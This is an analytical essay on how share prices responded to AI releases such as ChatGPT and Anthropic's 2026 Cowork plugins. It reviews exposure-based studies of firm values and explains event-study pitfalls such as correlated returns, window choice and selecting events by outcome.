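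Near-term news can also change what investors believe about distant years. In June, Accenture cut the midpoint of its 2026 growth forecast by half a percentage point. If that half point were lost for good and nothing else changed, the company's value would fall by about 0.5%, yet the shares fell by as much as 20%. Nearly all of the fall must have had another cause, most likely what investors inferred about later years. Salesforce shares also dropped sharply on 2 December, after a strong quarter came with a weak forecast (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*). A forecast like this gives a date for the first disappointment, but the price reaction doesn't show how long it will last.

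### Lost sales and saved labour

Even a correct date for a vendor's losses might not be the date when work is automated, because a vendor can lose money for reasons unrelated to anyone's job.

Suppose a customer pays a software vendor $100 a month for each of its 1,000 staff, or $100,000 in total. If the customer uses agents to do some of the work and cuts its staff to 800, the vendor's monthly revenue drops to $80,000. Revenue drops by the same amount if the customer keeps all 1,000 staff but a start-up uses AI to write a cheap rival product, and the vendor has to cut its price to $80 to keep the customer. Investors who expected either scenario would mark the vendor's shares down by about the same amount, even though agents automate a fifth of the customer's jobs in the first scenario and none in the second.

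Investors were thinking about both kinds of pressure in February. Paul Wick, chief investment officer at Seligman Investments, told Struta that job cuts at large companies were hurting vendors that charge per user, but that he saw no real sign of companies dropping large vendors for software they had written themselves with AI. So a vendor's revenue can fall because its customers need fewer workers, even if they keep using its software.

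A vendor may also find a way to charge for the automation. Borges gave the example of charging for each customer service call the software completes, instead of each customer service worker. If that pricing catches on, agents could replace many workers while the vendor's shares rise. Sanjay Poonen, who runs the data security company Cohesity, told Goldman that this pricing is hard to sustain, because results are difficult to measure and software buyers usually have fixed budgets.

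Vendors also save labour on product development, because their engineers use the same AI coding tools as the start-ups. But Borges expects cheaper code to attract more competitors, which would push prices down, so customers may end up with much of the saving. Rick Sherlund, a software investment adviser, saw limits to both effects. He estimated that coding is only about 15–20% of the work of building a large business system. The rest includes designing workflows and controlling who can see which data.

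For a firm that only uses agents, such as the law firm with the contract-review plugin, the size of the gain depends on its costs. Suppose it has revenue of $100 million and spends $60 million on staff and $20 million on other costs. If agents let it cut staff costs by 10%, its profit rises 30%, from $20 million to $26 million, and investors would pay much more for it. If rival firms then get the same agents and competition lowers its fees by $6 million, the savings go to clients and profit falls back to $20 million. The firm's share price is then roughly what it was at the start, even though agents have taken over a tenth of the paid work.

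The portion of the saving that firms keep therefore matters as much for their share prices as how fast agents spread. Goldman's optimism about the S&P 500 in April relied on firms keeping a good part of it. The bank expected AI to raise profit margins across many companies, according to the Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs has a bullish message on the S&P 500*. Estimates of how much each group of firms has gained or lost come from comparing many companies at once. A fall in one vendor's share price, or in an index of vendors, combines the effects of lost customers, lower prices and fewer users, and only the last is closely tied to automated work.

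### The discount rate

A higher discount rate can also lower a price when expected payments stay the same. For the invented vendor, a rise from 9% to 10.25% would cut the price from $100 to $80, with no expected loss to put a date on. Profit forecasts would not show which had happened, because neither a higher discount rate nor a distant loss changes them. So the record forecasts of February 2026 point to a fall in terminal value only if investors were not also demanding a higher return from software firms.

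Investors may well have been demanding a higher return for holding these shares. In its research, the insurer Allianz attributes falls of 25–30% at leading firms, despite solid results, to lost confidence in their business model, and adds that investors did not know how to price the risk from AI. In standard theory, such uncertainty raises the required return only if investors can't spread the risk by owning many different shares. They can spread the risk that a vendor loses to one particular rival, but it is harder to diversify away the risk that agents hurt software, data, advertising and consulting firms all at once.

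A rise in the return that investors want from all shares is easier to rule out, because it would have lowered prices across the whole market, most of all for companies that expect their profits far in the future. Struta reports that the S&P's North American software index fell more than 20% in the year to 6 February while the S&P 500 was flat. So the change was specific to software and similar industries, although interest rates give further evidence of what investors expect from AI in general.

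If investors wanted a higher return from software firms, the firms' shares should have earned more than usual afterwards, even if expected profits didn't improve. The shares had recovered by October, but forecast profits had also risen, so we can't tell from the recovery which of the two explanations is right.

The level of the discount rate also affects the conversion. If the right rate for the vendor had been 12% all along, only 48% of its value would lie beyond year 10, and a 20% fall in price would imply a 42% chance of losing all value after that year, instead of 32%. The latest a total loss could start would move from about year 34 to about year 22.

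## Which kinds of firms gained and lost around AI releases?

A fall in one vendor's share price reflects several effects, but researchers can separate some of them by comparing many firms around the same release. They rank the firms by exposure to AI, then check whether the most exposed did better or worse than the least exposed. The result depends heavily on how they measure exposure. Some look at the work a firm's staff do, others at the product it sells, and others at how its shares have moved in weeks when people used more AI.

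### Firms whose staff do work that AI can do

In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) studied the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to learn whether investors expected a firm to gain if a chatbot could do part of its employees' work.

The researchers built their measure from O\*NET, a US government database that breaks 923 occupations down into 19,265 tasks. A language model rated each task by whether generative AI could help people do it more efficiently. Gregor Schubert, one of the researchers, said in a talk transcribed in the Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight 2* (2026) that the threshold was a 50% gain in productivity. About 36% of the tasks were rated as directly or indirectly exposed, according to *Generative AI and Firm Values*, a summary of the paper by the asset manager Mirova.

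The researchers then calculated each firm's exposure to AI by averaging occupational exposure across its staff. An occupation's exposure is roughly the share of its tasks that AI could speed up. They took each firm's mix of occupations from Revelio Labs data, which draws on millions of public employee profiles. If 60% of a firm's staff work in an occupation with 50% exposure and the other 40% in one with 10% exposure, the firm's exposure is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%. Across 2,518 firms, the average exposure was 35.4%.

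White-collar occupations averaged 40% exposure, against 9% for blue-collar and service occupations, and better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed. IBM and other large service companies in data processing, publishing and telecommunications topped Schubert's list of the most exposed companies. Industry explained only 31% of the differences in exposure between firms, which left enough variation to compare firms within the same industry.

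They sorted the firms into five groups by exposure and followed a portfolio that bought the most exposed group and sold the least exposed group short. Selling short means selling borrowed shares, which makes money if their price falls, so the portfolio earns the difference between the two groups' returns. From 30 November to 14 December it earned 0.44% a day, or almost 5% over the 11 trading days.

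The gap had shown no obvious trend before the release, and it did not close afterwards. It widened again when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, according to Schubert. Ordinary differences between the groups, such as company size or profitability, may explain part of the gap. After adjusting for five such factors, Mirova reports a return of 0.35% a day, or a little under 4% over the window.

The 5% is only the difference between the exposed firms and the others. The exposed firms could have gained 5% while the others stayed flat, or stayed flat while the others lost 5%.

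Some exposed firms might have gained because they sell AI rather than because their staff could use it. Eisfeldt and colleagues tested this by excluding the technology sector and by comparing firms only within their industries. They also controlled for four signs that a firm was in the AI business, including AI keywords in its annual report and a place on Goldman Sachs's list of companies likely to benefit. Those signs predicted returns, but staff exposure still did too. None of these signs shows whether AI could replace what a firm sells, which was the worry in February 2026.

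#### Core and supplemental tasks

A firm can profit from AI by employing fewer people or by making its existing workers more productive. To distinguish the two, Eisfeldt and colleagues used O\*NET's division of tasks into core tasks, which are central to a job, and supplemental ones. If AI can do the core tasks, the employer may not need the worker. If it can only do supplemental tasks, such as taking notes in meetings, the worker has more time for the rest. Proofreaders and web developers are exposed mostly through core tasks, and financial managers and pharmacy aides mostly through supplemental ones.

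Exposure through core tasks affected share prices 75% more than overall exposure did, so investors seem to have valued AI's potential to replace staff more than its potential to help them.

After the release, an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than average had 8% fewer job adverts and 0.6% lower hourly wages. The effect on adverts was 66% larger, and the effect on wages 97% larger, for occupations exposed only through core tasks. Firms with more exposed staff cut their adverts for exposed jobs by more than other firms did. Analysts raised their profit forecasts for these firms, and the firms' quarterly profitability rose more than that of other firms.

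That is fairly good evidence that investors had the direction right. But the job adverts run only to August 2023, and a fall in adverts for one role doesn't mean the firm hired fewer people overall. Schubert said in May 2026 that other researchers had mostly found small effects on employment so far.

Share prices also rose more at firms with more data of their own or more staff skilled in handling it. The researchers suggest this is one reason competition might not force firms to pass all the savings on to customers, since a new rival can buy the same AI model but can't easily buy an established firm's records.

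#### Limits of the ChatGPT study

The 5% comes from a single event, so anything else that favoured firms with many office workers in those two weeks would look like an effect of ChatGPT. The researchers based the length of the window on how much people were discussing ChatGPT on Twitter, and Mirova notes that this choice is open to challenge.

Mirova also points out that the study jointly tests whether investors priced exposure and whether a language model can judge it. If the ratings were partly wrong, some exposed firms would have ended up in the wrong group, and the true effect could be larger than the measured one. ChatGPT in 2022 mainly answered questions, so the 5% reflects how investors valued help from a chatbot. They might have valued an agent that carries out the whole task quite differently.

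### Firms whose products reach customers digitally

Green, Li and Papanikolaou (2026), in *Generative AI Product Displacement Risk*, ranked firms by what they sell. According to Borri and colleagues' paper on agents and jobs, the study found that firms whose products are easier to deliver digitally underperformed around the launch of the Cowork plugins.

Products delivered digitally are easy to replace. A legal publisher's research reaches lawyers as text on a screen, and so do an AI system's answers. A new rival needs no factory or delivery vans and can offer its product to every customer on launch day. A cement maker faces no such rival, even if AI could do much of its office work.

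The measure also helps explain the falls on 3 February. Shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell legal research, fell sharply even though the legal plugin did not do legal research. Investors comparing the plugin's features with each company's products would probably have sold other shares first. It looks more like investors made a rough judgement that any company selling information on a screen had become riskier.

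But AI can't necessarily make a product just because it is easy to deliver. Video streaming and tax software are both delivered over the internet, while an office agent threatens only the tax software. A measure based on a firm's own products would also miss investment firms such as Ares and KKR, which were exposed through the software companies they owned or lent to.

The result also comes from one launch, and software shares were already falling before it. In a ranking with software companies near the top, the highest-ranked firms would have underperformed in many weeks of that winter, even without a release.

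Broader evidence shows that firms suffer when others invent something close to what they do. *Measuring Creative Destruction* (Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues, 2026) compares the technology that each firm describes in its annual report with other firms' patents. Its combined measure covers displacement both in the market for a firm's product and in the technology the firm uses in production. Where this measure was higher, profits, revenue, employment and capital all fell. So investors had some reason to mark down firms that a new technology might displace. However, the measure covers inventions of every kind and provides little evidence of how much damage AI agents in particular will do.

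### Firms that maintain old computer systems, and their customers

Many large organisations still run on old software that few people know how to change, and other firms earn money by maintaining and modernising it. If agents can do this work, those firms may lose business, while their customers should save money.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* includes an event study of the AI-agent news of 24 February 2026. From 23 to 25 February, the vendors had an average cumulative abnormal return of −6.4%, compared with −2.6% for firms that rely heavily on old systems. The comparison group had seven firms.

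Product displacement would explain why the vendors' shares fell, but not why the users' shares did. If agents make old systems cheaper to run, the users' shares should rise. Investors may have expected the savings to take years, or to go to the users' own customers. They may also have been selling anything connected with old technology. With so few firms, the users' fall could have been unrelated to agents.

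One company can move these averages a lot. If one of the eight vendors fell 20 points more than the others, it would lower the group's average by 2.5 points. The paper is mainly a theoretical account of how AI agents could change financial markets, and it describes its event study as "intentionally exploratory". The result fits the pattern of the Cowork falls but would not be enough to establish that pattern.

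### Firms whose shares rise when AI use grows

All three of these measures require somebody to decide in advance what makes a firm exposed. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri and colleagues instead inferred exposure from share prices, by measuring how each firm's shares moved in weeks when AI use grew quickly, whatever the reason.

For AI use they had OpenRouter's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 380 trillion tokens. For each week they calculated the growth in three series:

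- tokens processed
- dollars spent
- number of active users.

The AI factor combines the three series into one index, with weights chosen to capture as much of their shared movement as possible. It captures 56.5% of their combined variation.

To get a firm's AI beta, they added the AI factor to the market model and fitted it to the firm's last 13 weekly returns:

R = a + β·AI + b·Rm

Here AI is the week's value of the AI factor and β is the AI beta. Under this model, when AI use grows one standard deviation faster than usual in a week, the shares with the highest betas rise by an average of about 2.9% after allowing for the market, and those with the lowest fall by about 3.4%.

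The firms with the highest and lowest betas are not obvious winners and losers from AI. Retail had the highest average beta of any industry, health care and non-durable consumer goods had negative averages, and technology's average was close to zero. Among S&P 500 companies, AppLovin, which sells advertising software to app developers, had the highest average beta, and the vaccine maker Moderna had the lowest. The chip designer AMD was also near the bottom.

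AppLovin had a high average beta over two years, but its shares were still among the hardest hit when investors began to worry about software in the winter of 2025–26. Agent use was growing extremely fast at the time.

#### What happened around releases

Each week, Borri and colleagues sorted firms by AI beta into five groups of about 680 and compared the highest group with the lowest. They did the same around 65 model releases. Of these, 29 came from what they call frontier providers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and 36 from other developers.

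From the day of a frontier release to five trading days later, the high-beta group beat the low-beta group by 1.7%. Adjusting for standard risk factors, such as company size and recent price trends, reduced the gap to 0.9%, which was only weakly significant. The response to the other 36 releases was weaker.

The gap also began to open before the frontier releases, and previews and leaks are one likely reason. Measured from five days before release, it reached about 3.5%, so perhaps half of it came before the release. For the other releases, the gap reached about 2%, with little movement beforehand.

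These results are not very surprising, because a high AI beta means that a firm's shares tend to rise when people use more AI, and people use more AI when a leading developer releases a better model. The event study mostly confirms that AI beta measures something real, and that it is stable enough for estimates from the previous 13 weeks to still apply around a release. It doesn't show why these firms gain, since a retailer could gain by using AI in its own business and a disk-drive maker by selling to data centres.

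#### What happened the rest of the time

High-beta firms also did better in ordinary weeks. Over 108 weeks from March 2024 to March 2026, the high group beat the low group by an average of 0.60% a week, which would compound to more than a third in a year. Without the weeks that had a frontier release, the gap was still 0.34% a week. Also leaving out weeks with other releases brought it to 0.33%, though this estimate is less certain because it uses fewer weeks.

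If each of the 29 frontier releases fell in a different week, a study of release dates would miss roughly two fifths of the total gap. That share would come from the other 79 weeks, at 0.34% each. The release weeks would account for the remaining three fifths, at about 1.3% each.

Releases matter a great deal, but a large part of the revaluation happened when no leading developer had released anything, so a forecaster who looked only at release days would miss it. Investors also learn about AI from companies' results, customers' spending and seeing the tools in use.

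#### Risk or good news

High-beta firms may have earned more because AI kept turning out better than investors expected, in which case the gap should disappear once investors catch up. Or investors may see these shares as risky and demand a higher return for holding them, in which case the gap would last. Borri and colleagues consider both explanations and do not settle on one. The concentration of gains around releases supports the first explanation. Gains in other weeks are harder to explain that way, although good news about AI also comes from sources other than releases.

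Earlier research doesn't settle the question either. Studies of older technologies found that shares which did well when new equipment became more productive earned lower average returns, the opposite of what Borri and colleagues find for AI.

The gap in returns is still 0.53% a week after adjusting for standard factors, including the high-beta group's better returns over the previous year, which might otherwise have explained it. It also remains after adjusting for the returns of technology shares, though it shrinks to 0.35% after adjusting for semiconductor shares. The gap was 0.52% when measured using only closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights, and an insignificant 0.23% using only open ones.

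Two years is also a short period over which to measure average returns, and these two years were a boom for AI. A beta based on 13 weeks of data is noisy. Because OpenRouter's users lean towards developers, the factor may be a poor measure of AI use in offices.

The AI factor's largest limitation for studying agents is that it counts every kind of AI use. When Borri and colleagues sorted firms by exposure to agent use alone, the differences in returns were mostly positive but too small and uncertain to be significant. In a later paper, they built an agentic beta and found that it predicts slower growth in job adverts.

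### Why the results differ in sign

| Study | What makes a firm exposed | Event | Result for exposed firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | Staff do tasks that AI can speed up | ChatGPT, 2022 | About 5% better than the least exposed firms over two weeks |
| Green, Li and Papanikolaou | Product is easy to deliver digitally | Cowork plugins, 2026 | Worse than other firms |
| *AI Agents in Financial Markets* | Maintains old systems, or relies on them | Agent news, 24 February 2026 | −6.4% for vendors, −2.6% for heavy users |
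| Borri and colleagues | Shares have risen with AI use | 29 frontier releases | 1.7% better than the lowest-beta firms, or 0.9% after adjustment |

Firms whose staff do work exposed to AI tended to gain value, and firms whose products are exposed tended to lose it. This is what we would expect if AI saves labour in the first case and displaces products in the second. AI beta fits neither category because it measures whether a firm's shares rise with AI use, but not why.

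For many firms, AI can both cut staff costs and reduce sales, and the net effect depends partly on how much they spend on staff. Suppose staff costs are 60% of revenue at a law firm and 30% at a software vendor. If AI cuts those costs by 10% at both, the law firm saves 6% of its revenue and the vendor saves 3%. If other costs stay the same, the law firm can lose up to 6% of its sales before it is worse off, and the vendor can lose only 3%. A software vendor's product is also easier to replace.

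For outsourcing firms, staff exposure and product exposure are nearly the same. Teleperformance sells the time of its call-centre staff, so an AI system that does their work also replaces the product. The Indian software exporters and Accenture are in a similar position. Firms like these could score high on staff exposure and still see their shares fall, because their customers can use AI to save the labour without them. IBM had the highest staff exposure on Schubert's list, but its shares fell in February 2026.

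The positive and negative reactions also come from different years, and investors' concerns changed in between. Schubert noted in his talk that the gains from exposure at some point become "priced in and anticipated". By 2026, investors may already have expected firms to save labour with AI, so only the threat to products was still news. In that case, share prices would fall at exposed vendors but rise little at firms that use AI, even if both effects were equally large. To test this, researchers would need to score the same firms on both measures and follow them through the same releases.

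#### Whether any of the studies measures speed

None of the four studies estimates how fast AI or agents will spread. The gain of almost 5% after ChatGPT and the shortfalls in the product studies are changes in value and, like the falls in vendors' shares, are consistent with more than one timing. For the invented vendor of the previous section, whose payments after year 5 make up 79% of its value, a 5% gain would fit payments that are 5% higher from the start, 6.3% higher from year 5 onwards, or 7.9% higher from year 10. The ChatGPT study's data on job adverts and profits show that some firms had begun to adjust within a year, but not how long the adjustment would take.

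AI beta seems more closely tied to diffusion, because the researchers calculate it from actual AI use. But share prices play no part in measuring how fast that use grows. The researchers also rescale each series so that its average growth is zero and its standard deviation is one. As a result, if AI use had grown twice as fast every week and share prices had moved exactly as they did, each firm's AI beta would be unchanged.

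Schubert treats exposure, adoption and value separately for a similar reason. He measures adoption by how many of a firm's job adverts mentioned generative AI skills by the end of 2024. Firms with more exposed staff mentioned these skills more often, but equally exposed firms differed a lot. Those that already had more technical staff, more managers and more complex jobs were further ahead.

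## How much of a fall was caused by the release?

Anthropic released the Cowork plugins on Friday 30 January 2026, and software shares fell sharply the following Tuesday. The plugins caused only the part of that fall that would not have happened without them. Nobody can observe that part directly, so any estimate depends on what else was pushing software shares down between 30 January and 6 February.

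### What else was moving software shares

Software shares were already falling when the plugins came out. *Options traders pile into tech hedges after software rout* (Goyder, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs's basket of software shares fell on Wednesday 4 February for the seventh trading day in a row, so the run began on 27 January, three trading days before the release. The earlier fall suggests that investors had other reasons to sell, which may still have applied in February. One was the launch of Cowork itself, which Semafor blamed for part of January's fall. These other reasons are a confound, because the method may credit the plugins with falls they didn't cause. The problem is smaller when measuring the effect of AI as a whole, since Cowork was also an AI release.

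Many companies were also publishing results. Microsoft's fall on 29 January came the day before the plugins were released. On 3 February, the day of the big falls, the payments company PayPal missed analysts' profit forecasts and replaced its chief executive. Its shares fell as much as 19% during the day, according to Bloomberg's *PayPal Shares Plunge After CEO Announcement, Profit Miss* (2026). Including PayPal in that day's losses wrongly attributes the effect of its own bad news to Anthropic's release. Weak results can't explain the whole decline, though, because most software firms met or beat forecasts that season, according to Chessum's *Short Interest Increases as Software Stocks Reprice* (2026).

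Investors also had older complaints. Struta describes how software companies' growth slowed from about 30% a year in 2021–22 and never recovered. The companies also paid staff heavily in shares, which dilutes existing owners' stakes. Orlando Bravo, whose firm Thoma Bravo buys software companies, called some of them "unbuyable" for this reason. These complaints may explain why investors were ready to sell, but they had been true for years, so they can't explain why shares fell on that particular Tuesday.

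BNN Bloomberg reported that energy, materials, consumer staples and industrial shares had each gained at least 10% since late October, and Reuters' *'Software-mageddon' leaves investors bargain-hunting but wary* (2026) describes investors leaving technology for sectors that had lagged. This shift is only partly a separate cause of the fall, because investors who sell software shares for fear of AI may move the money into those sectors.

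Hedge funds, which can also bet on falling prices, were selling heavily. The fraction of software shares on loan, a sign of short selling, had been rising since September 2025, according to Chessum. By early February, hedge funds had cut their net exposure to software (what they own minus what they have sold short) by two fifths since the start of the year, to a record low. *AI Fear Trade?* (Kumaresan, 2026) cites Goldman data showing that hedge funds' short sales of American shares were about twice their purchases from 30 January to 5 February.

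Some of this selling was probably the market pricing in the news about the plugins, so it would be wrong to subtract all of it as a separate cause. But Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Ford and Reinicke that once shares have fallen far enough, "that creates negative momentum, and then other people sell." A release may therefore start a fall that becomes much larger than the release justifies.

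Private credit funds, which lend directly to companies in place of banks, were also in trouble. BIS's *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026) estimates that their loans to software-as-a-service firms grew from almost $8 billion in 2015 to over $500 billion by the end of 2025, or 19% of all their direct loans. Bloomberg's *Distressed Software Loans Swell by $18 Billion in Span of Weeks* (2026) reports that $17.7 billion of American technology companies' loans fell to prices that signal a serious risk of default in the four weeks to 4 February, a period mostly before the plugins were released.

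The worry about loans was largely a worry about AI. Listed funds that lent heavily to software firms did about 5 percentage points worse from October than those that lent little. The worry could also have pushed software shares down, because buyout firms borrow to buy software companies and bid less when loans cost more.

Finally, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's coding model both came out on Thursday of the same week, 5 February. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI promoted its model for documents and presentations as well as code, which brought it closer to ordinary business software. The week's $611 billion loss therefore reflects at least three AI releases, and the weekly total can't show how much each one contributed.

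### A rough size for the plugins' effect

The iShares software fund lost more than 14% in the six trading days to 3 February, but only 4.6% on 3 February. The S&P 500 fell 0.84% that day. If software shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market, the market's fall accounts for about 1 percentage point of the fund's loss that day, leaving an abnormal return of −3.6%, about a quarter of the six-day loss.

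This estimate could be too low because investors may have started reacting to the plugins on Friday or Monday. Technology also makes up nearly a third of the S&P 500, so any damage to software pulled down the index too, and subtracting the market's fall removes some of the effect we want to measure. The estimate could also be too high, because the 3.6 points include everything else that hurt software on Tuesday, such as selling by funds that were cutting their losses.

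The plugins explain much more of the fall in legal publishing. RELX, Wolters Kluwer, Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom lost between 13% and 20% that day, while software as a whole lost about 4%. If we treat that 4% as the effect of general gloom about software, 9 to 16 percentage points remain. Thomson Reuters did not publish its results until two days later, and poor growth at other software companies does not explain why legal publishers fell so much further. A plugin for lawyers is by far the most likely cause of this extra fall.

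### Anthropic's view

Scott White, who heads Anthropic's products for businesses, told the *Wall Street Journal* that connecting the market's performance to any single product release was an overreach. He also thought Cowork could help software vendors, because customers would get more out of the software they already had (Bousquette, 2026, *Anthropic Pushes Claude Deeper Into Knowledge Work*).

Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because Cowork is more useful when it connects to other companies' software, and vendors that see it as a threat have less reason to cooperate. The update Anthropic announced that day, 24 February, added connections to Docusign and to LegalZoom, which had lost a fifth of its value three weeks earlier.

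White was largely right about the software index, given everything else that was happening. His argument is weaker for the legal publishers and IBM. IBM's shares fell 13% on 23 February, their worst day since October 2000, after Anthropic wrote in a blog post that its tools could help modernise programs in Cobol, an old language that runs on IBM's mainframe computers. The post was about a business IBM is known for, and the shares fell the same day. But Citrini Research's essay about AI upending the economy had gone viral the night before and also helped push software shares down that Monday.

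### Why 50 firms can count as three

A better approach would be to run an event study on many firms at once. The usual test assumes that each firm's abnormal return is a separate piece of evidence. That was reasonable for MacKinlay's 600 earnings announcements, which came on many different days. But after an AI release, every firm has the same event date, and software shares tend to move together even after allowing for the market.

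The cost of this is easy to calculate. If n firms have equally variable abnormal returns, with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With independent firms, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/n. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which is the same as having fewer independent firms:

effective number of firms = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 50 firms and an average correlation of 0.3, the sample counts as 50/(1 + 49 × 0.3) = 3.2 independent firms. Adding firms barely helps, since a thousand with the same correlation would count as 3.3.

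A correlation of 0.3 is high for ordinary times, but much smaller correlations also make standard tests unreliable. *Event-Study Methodology*, a working paper by Kolari and Pynnönen, cites an average of 0.04 for daily returns within an American industry after removing the market's influence. It calculates that with 100 firms and a correlation of 0.05, a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gives them more than 40% of the time. Kolari and Pynnönen also drew samples of up to 50 electronics companies on random dates, when nothing in particular had happened. The average correlation was under 0.04, yet the standard test statistics varied over 1.5 times as much as they should have.

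There are two common remedies. A researcher can combine the firms into one portfolio and compare its return on the event day with its own usual daily variation, which already reflects how the firms move together. Alternatively, the researcher can estimate the average correlation r from the months before the event and shrink the t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error, which needs to be about 2 to pass the usual 5% threshold). For a standard test that estimates the variance from the spread of returns across firms on the event day, the corrected value is

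t × √((1 − r)/(1 + (n − 1)r))

For 50 firms whose abnormal returns have an average correlation of 0.3, the correction lowers a t-statistic of 5 to about 1.1. Kolari and Pynnönen (2010) find in *Event Study Testing with Cross-sectional Correlation of Abnormal Returns* that it detects real effects better than the portfolio method. The correction assumes that the event leaves the correlation unchanged. If investors sell a whole sector at once, the correlation probably rises, and even the corrected test then overstates the significance of the fall.

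*AI Agents in Financial Markets* does not correct its standard errors for correlation between the vendors' returns. The eight vendors' average return was −6.4%, with a standard error of 1.4 points and a t-statistic of 4.6. If their abnormal returns had a correlation of 0.3 with each other, the corrected t-statistic would be about 2.2.

#### Comparing exposed firms with others

Comparing exposed firms with less exposed ones cancels out news that affects all firms. But exposed firms also share other traits, and news about those traits can look like an effect of the release. *Past is Prologue* (Cohn, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) measured how common this is by testing, for each trading day from 1991 to 2021, whether various traits of American firms were related to their stock returns.

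A typical firm trait was statistically significant at the 1% level on more than 20% of days, compared with the 1% expected by chance. For traits such as size, the figure could exceed 50%. Clustering, a common adjustment for correlation within industries, still left more than 10% of days significant. The standard errors would have had to be two to three times as large to bring the rate down to 1%. The same correction to the comparison of vendors with other firms in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* would move its t-statistic from −1.95 to between −0.65 and −1.

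Cohn and colleagues recommend comparing the event day with earlier days. Suppose firms with digital products did 2% worse than others on 3 February, and the gap was at least that large, in either direction, on 12 of the previous 100 trading days. There is then a 12% chance of seeing such a gap on an ordinary day, so it is weak evidence that the release had an effect. This test misses some real effects, especially for traits such as firm size that often affect returns on ordinary days too. In a survey of leading finance journals, Cohn and colleagues found that only 13% of comparable studies of a single event had used it.

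### The choice of window

The plugins show how much depends on the event window. Day 0 is 30 January, when Anthropic released them.

| Window | Dates | What it would capture |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 to day 1 | 30 January–2 February | Neither Microsoft's fall nor the falls of 3 February |
| Day −1 to day 1 | 29 January–2 February | Microsoft's fall after its results, but not the falls of 3 February |
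| Day 0 to day 2 | 30 January–3 February | The falls of 3 February, and PayPal's bad news |
| Day −3 to day 3 | 27 January–4 February | All of these, and all seven days of the Goldman basket's losing run |

A researcher using the second window would find that Microsoft's shares fell sharply around the release, and might attribute the effect of its financial results to the plugins. Standard short windows would also miss the reaction to the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, when chip shares fell a week after it released its R1 model.

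Window choice matters even more for the study of late February in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*. The vendors' return is −6.4% if the window begins on 23 February, but −0.9% if it begins a day later. So about 5.5 of the 6.4 points came on Monday 23 February, the day after the Citrini essay came out. With the later start, the return for firms that rely heavily on old systems changes from −2.6% to +0.3%.

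The study includes the Monday because it treats that day's news coverage and Tuesday's market reaction as one shock, which is reasonable. It also measures returns against a group of software firms, so some of the essay's effect on software in general should cancel out. Vendors did worse than users in all three windows it tested. But the size of the effect depends almost entirely on one day with two big pieces of news.

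Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing the window before they see any returns and by reporting results for several windows. If the release time is known, minute-by-minute prices are better, because far less other news comes out in half an hour than in three days.

### Remembering only the falls

People remember the Cowork plugins because share prices fell after their release. Few people cite the plugins Anthropic released on 24 February, for financial analysis, investment banking and equity research, as a market event. According to Reuters' *US software stocks to keep rebounding, says Goldman Sachs prime brokerage note* (2026), the S&P software index rose over 4% that week, even though hedge funds were betting against the sector as heavily as they ever had. Investors may have decided by then that they had sold too much, or they may have welcomed the new connections to existing software.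 An estimate of the average effect of a plugin release should include both the week prices fell and the week they rose.

Selecting events by their outcome can make releases appear to have an effect when they have none. Suppose that 65 AI releases have no effect on software shares, and that the sector's three-day return relative to the market has a standard deviation of 2.5%. If the 65 windows don't overlap, the worst of them will typically show a fall of about 6%. That fall would make headlines, and a list of the five worst would look like strong evidence that AI releases hurt software firms.

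Academic studies can have the same problem. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* covers three dates and bases its main test on 24 February, partly because that date "generates the strongest cross-sectional separation in the data". On 27 January, when Anthropic promoted its agents for service work, vendors returned −2.2% and users −1.0%. On 5 March, after an Anthropic report on jobs, users did worse, returning −3.1% while vendors returned about zero. The three dates together are much weaker evidence than 24 February alone that investors punish vendors more.

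The solution is to list every release that meets a fixed rule, such as all new models from five named developers, including those that nobody noticed.

### Explanations written after the fact

Newspapers usually explain a fall on the day it happens, so they attribute it to a recent event. On 3 February, the plugins were the obvious candidate. Zahn wrote that the sell-off "came in response to" them. Bloomberg's *‘Get Me Out’* described investors' anxiety on Tuesday "after" Anthropic released a tool for lawyers, but didn't explain why investors would have waited since Friday. Struta blamed coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, different products that threaten software companies in a different way.

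These reports are still useful evidence, because reporters talk to traders, who know something about why they sold. But when ten outlets name the same cause, they may be repeating one another, and a trader's explanation may come from that morning's news. Coverage can also add to a fall. Some investors probably first heard about the plugins from articles about the falls, and sold because of what they read.

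We can test an explanation for a fall by checking how often the same kind of news came out and prices didn't fall, as with the 24 February plugins. We can also collect predictions before the event, because an investor who named in advance the firms a legal plugin would hurt deserves more credence than one who named them afterwards.

### What a convincing study needs

To avoid all these problems, researchers would fix their list of releases before looking at any prices, use the exact time of each release, and predict which firms should fall more than others. They would also run the same test on placebo dates, when nobody released anything. If the placebo dates show an effect as large as the real ones, the method is picking up something other than releases.

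This can easily happen when a trend is already under way. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied whether new Claude models raised developers' output at one company. AI use was growing across the company, and a simple before-and-after comparison gave an effect for August 2025, a placebo month with no launch, as large as the effects of the real releases. Comparing AI users with non-users in the same month still gave a placebo effect of 0.09, about the same as for the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Software shares were also following a trend in the winter of 2025–26, so a study of the plugins needs the same placebo check.

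Researchers can also remove the effect of other news directly. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) estimates how US government bond yields moved around AI releases, then repeats the estimate after removing the parts of those movements related to economic surprises, the tone of the news and the VIX, an index of the volatility investors expect. Adjusting for the tone of the news and the VIX could remove some of the release's own effect, because a frightening AI release can make the news more negative and raise the VIX.

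| Evidence | Releases chosen without regard to prices | Firms ranked beforehand | Comparison with ordinary days | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press accounts of 3 February | No | No | No | Some prices by the hour |
| *AI Agents in Financial Markets* | Partly: three dates, with the main one chosen partly for its result | Yes, by business and company filings | No | Daily |
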